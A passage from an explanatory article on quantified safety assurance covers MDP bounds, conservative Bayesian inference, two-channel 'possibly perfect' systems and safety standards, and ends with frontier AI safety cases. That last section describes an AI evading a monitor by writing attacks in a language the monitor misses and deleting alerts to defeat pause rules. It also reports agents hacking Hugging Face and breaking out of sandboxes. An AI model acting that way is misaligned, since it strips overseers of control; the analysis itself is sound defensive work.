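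An MDP also fits into this scheme, except that the bound on the model can be above zero. If the bound is 10⁻⁶, the total risk is at most 10⁻⁶ plus the probabilities that the components violate their conditions. Krook and colleagues mention probabilistic model checking as a possible extension but do not develop it.

### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose that the cart's risk is at most 10⁻⁶ per trip if all five supports hold, and that an assessor has a 1 per cent doubt about them, for instance because the model might be wrong. If nothing is known about the cart's behaviour in that case, the risk could be as high as 1. The overall bound is then

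0.99 · 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 · 1 ≈ 0.010001

So the assessor can support a claim of only about 0.01 per trip. Tightening the proven bound from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would change this to 0.010000001. A doubt of 0.2 per cent about each of the five supports is enough to reach the same total.

In general, the overall risk is at most (1 − d) · p + d · r, where p is the proved bound, d is the doubt and r is the risk if a support fails. A limit on r helps as much as a reduction in d:

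| Doubt d | Risk r if a support fails | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.000011 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.000002 |

A pressure-sensitive bumper that cuts the power could provide such a limit, if the evidence for it does not depend on the MDP.

Supervised trips can also reduce the doubt. Suppose the cart completes 1,000 trips without an accident. If the model is wrong, each trip has some unknown accident probability θ. A large θ would probably have caused an accident by now, and a very small θ adds little risk. The worst value is about 1 in 1,000, which still gives a 37 per cent chance of 1,000 safe trips. If the initial doubt was 1 per cent, this value gives an updated risk of about 4.7 · 10⁻⁶ for the next trip. The general approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, looks for the worst beliefs compatible with what the assessor has stated.

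Without a proof, the same 1,000 trips would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk is below about 0.003. The improvement comes from the assessor's 99 per cent confidence in the supports. If the assessor were initially only 90 per cent confident, the result would rise to about 4 · 10⁻⁵. The calculation assumes that trips are independent and all have the same risk, so it does not cover a move to another hall.

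### "Possibly perfect" components

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) study a system in which an accident requires two channels to fail. Channel A is complex, and tests show how often it fails. Channel B is simple enough for developers to try to prove that it will never fail, but it is only "possibly perfect" because the proof or its assumptions could be wrong. When estimating the risk of an accident, the probability of such an error is multiplied by channel A's small probability of failure instead of being added to it.

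For the cart, channel A could be a learned driving policy, and channel B a safety filter that uses a laser scanner to check the stopping distance. Let p_A be the probability that the policy does something dangerous on a random trip, and p_B the probability that the filter is imperfect. An accident requires the policy to fail and the filter to be imperfect, so

P(accident) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A · p_B

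Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect filter fails on every trip on which the policy fails. The risk that both fail on a trip is then at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is the probability that the policy fails on a trip and p_B is the probability that the filter is imperfect. The probabilities can be multiplied because the filter's perfection is a fixed property of its design, so when p_A and p_B are known, learning that the filter is imperfect does not change how often the policy fails. If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the risk is at most 10⁻⁵ per trip.

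Multiplying the failure rates of the policy and the filter does not usually give the rate at which both fail. If each fails on one trip in 1,000, they may both fail on the same difficult trips, and the combined rate could be one in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

Perfection also matters over a long service life. A filter with a 99 per cent chance of being perfect has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing, however many trips the cart makes. A filter that fails with probability 0.0001 per trip is almost certain to fail at least once in 100,000 trips.

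In practice the assessor doesn't know p_A or p_B exactly, and the two uncertainties may be correlated. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the developers worked well, in which case p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001. If they worked badly, p_A is 0.01 and p_B is 0.1. The average values are 0.00109 and 0.0109, and their product is 1.2 · 10⁻⁵. The correct risk is the average of the products, 10⁻⁴, which is more than eight times as high.

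Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that a shared mistake makes both channels fail. The overall risk is then roughly C + p_A · p_B. If C is 0.001, it is 100 times the product, 10⁻⁵. A policy and a filter built on the same MDP share all the model's errors, so C could be large. A filter that uses a different sensor and a simple braking formula shares fewer errors with the policy.

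The filter can also cause an accident by stopping the cart needlessly, for example in front of a forklift truck. Littlewood and Rushby analyse such interventions separately, because a reliable channel A does not protect against them.

### Objections to numerical confidence

All of these calculations need a probability that the model is wrong, and this is usually somebody's opinion. Assessors can count how often a motor overheats, but they have no large collection of similar models from which to count how often such models are wrong. Two competent assessors could easily disagree over whether the probability is 1 or 10 per cent, and that difference has a large effect on the result.

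*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) reviewed methods that calculate confidence in a safety case from confidence in its parts. It found that the methods can give implausible results, and that their proponents had usually supported them only with illustrative examples.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, argue that earlier methods examine the structure of the argument instead of the system, and rely on subjective data that others cannot easily check. They estimate a property of the system directly. In their example, a taxiing aircraft must stay within 2 m of the centre line. They use camera images, the neural network's estimates and a detector for unusual images to calculate the probability at each moment that the aircraft is within this limit. A controller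 could slow or stop the aircraft if this probability falls.

This number depends on modelling choices too. The model divides the aircraft's sideways position into nine ranges, seven of which are within 2 m of the centre line. Asaadi and colleagues designed it to treat all positions as equally likely when its inputs are unlike the data used to build it. If this means that all nine ranges have the same probability, the model would give 7/9, or 78 per cent, confidence that the aircraft is within its limit, even though it has no useful information. Dividing each of the two outer ranges into seven would lower this to one third for the same aircraft.

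Bloomfield and Rushby propose a different approach, called Assurance 2.0, in which developers look for "defeaters", or specific reasons why the argument might be wrong. They must refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. "The floor may be oily near the paint shop" is more useful to an engineer than "1 per cent doubt", because someone can check the floor.

Leaving out the number would not remove the doubt, and even a rough figure shows where more work would help. For the cart, another year spent on a tighter bound would achieve almost nothing, while a week of braking tests might greatly reduce the risk that the model is wrong. The numbers are useful for such comparisons, but nobody should quote 4.7 · 10⁻⁶ as the cart's measured risk.

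### What the standards require

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists topics the case must address but does not prescribe a design or verification method. A developer can therefore use an MDP bound as evidence, together with arguments for its assumptions. UL 4600 also requires measurements during operation that can reveal when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. The cart's supporting argument about detecting violated assumptions corresponds to this requirement.

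ISO 26262, one of several standards for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. According to Krook and colleagues, its 2018 edition lists formal methods for software architecture and for individual software units, where engineers usually treat a program in terms of its inputs and outputs. It makes no recommendation about formal methods for feedback systems, which are what an MDP bound describes. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and requires an argument that the AI system meets its safety requirements, including evidence about data, testing and operation. Most of its guidance is about machine learning, so it suits a neural network policy better than a policy table computed by value iteration.

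Aviation has the most detailed rules for formal evidence. DO-178C is the main guidance for airborne software, and its supplement DO-333 allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The applicant must use a notation with a precise meaning, justify that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false, and state and justify every assumption. Ordinary value iteration with the usual stopping rule would not meet the second requirement, because it can report a false property as true. Interval iteration could meet it. The applicant must still run some tests on the actual computer.

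DO-178C addresses whether software meets its requirements. For a collision avoidance table, a proof under DO-333 could show that the software looks up the right advisory. The system-level safety assessment covers whether that advisory keeps the aircraft apart, so a closed-loop result such as the ACAS X analysis belongs there.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. The guidance is therefore relevant to a network trained by supervised learning to imitate an MDP table, but it does not cover a policy learned by trial and error. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had already explored formal methods for neural networks in a 2023 report, using a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing.

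### Safety cases for frontier AI

Some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

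卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. This gives at least one person a reason to look for defeaters, which people writing a case for their own project have a reason to overlook. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

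Nobody has an adequate MDP for an AI agent that writes software and uses the internet. Long argues that applying safety engineering methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems, so it is unclear how to use them or whether they work. Existing proposals also make different kinds of claims, such as that a system is honest, which value iteration cannot establish. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes training an AI system through debate and then arguing that it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest during deployment, and that its users can tolerate some errors.

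The best candidates for formal bounds are the systems around the AI. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends dividing an AI system into subsystems, such as an agent and a program that monitors its outputs. Developers first assess the harm each subsystem could cause alone, then the harm their interactions could cause. Some of the controls are simple enough to model. Under OpenAI's guidelines, for example, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A finite model of this rule needs only a few states for the alert, the timer and the training run. The analyst can verify the rule for every possible AI policy, so a proof that training never continues past a missed deadline would require no assumptions about the AI's goals or reasoning.

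It would still require a complete list of what the AI can do to the timer, the alert and the computers that run them. If the AI can delete alerts and the model has no such action, the proof fails as the motor's proof did when the fan jammed. This is a realistic concern. After its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone (isolating a model from other systems) for containment. It now has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Such tests can find missing actions but cannot show that none remain.

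Probabilistic bounds are harder to defend because an AI system may adapt to its monitor. Suppose a monitor detects 99 per cent of harmful actions in a test but misses everything written in an unusual programming language. If the AI discovers this, it can use that language for every step of an attack and never be detected. An interval MDP could allow for this by letting the adversary choose any detection probability from 0 to 1, but the worst-case bound would then be 1.

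Formal models of pause rules, permissions and alert systems are worth building because they take little effort and can reveal design errors like the one in the lane-change software. They can support a narrow claim, such as "an unanswered alert always stops the run", but a claim that the AI itself is safe needs other evidence. As long as developers are seriously unsure which actions are possible, that uncertainty will matter more than any number a model checker produces.
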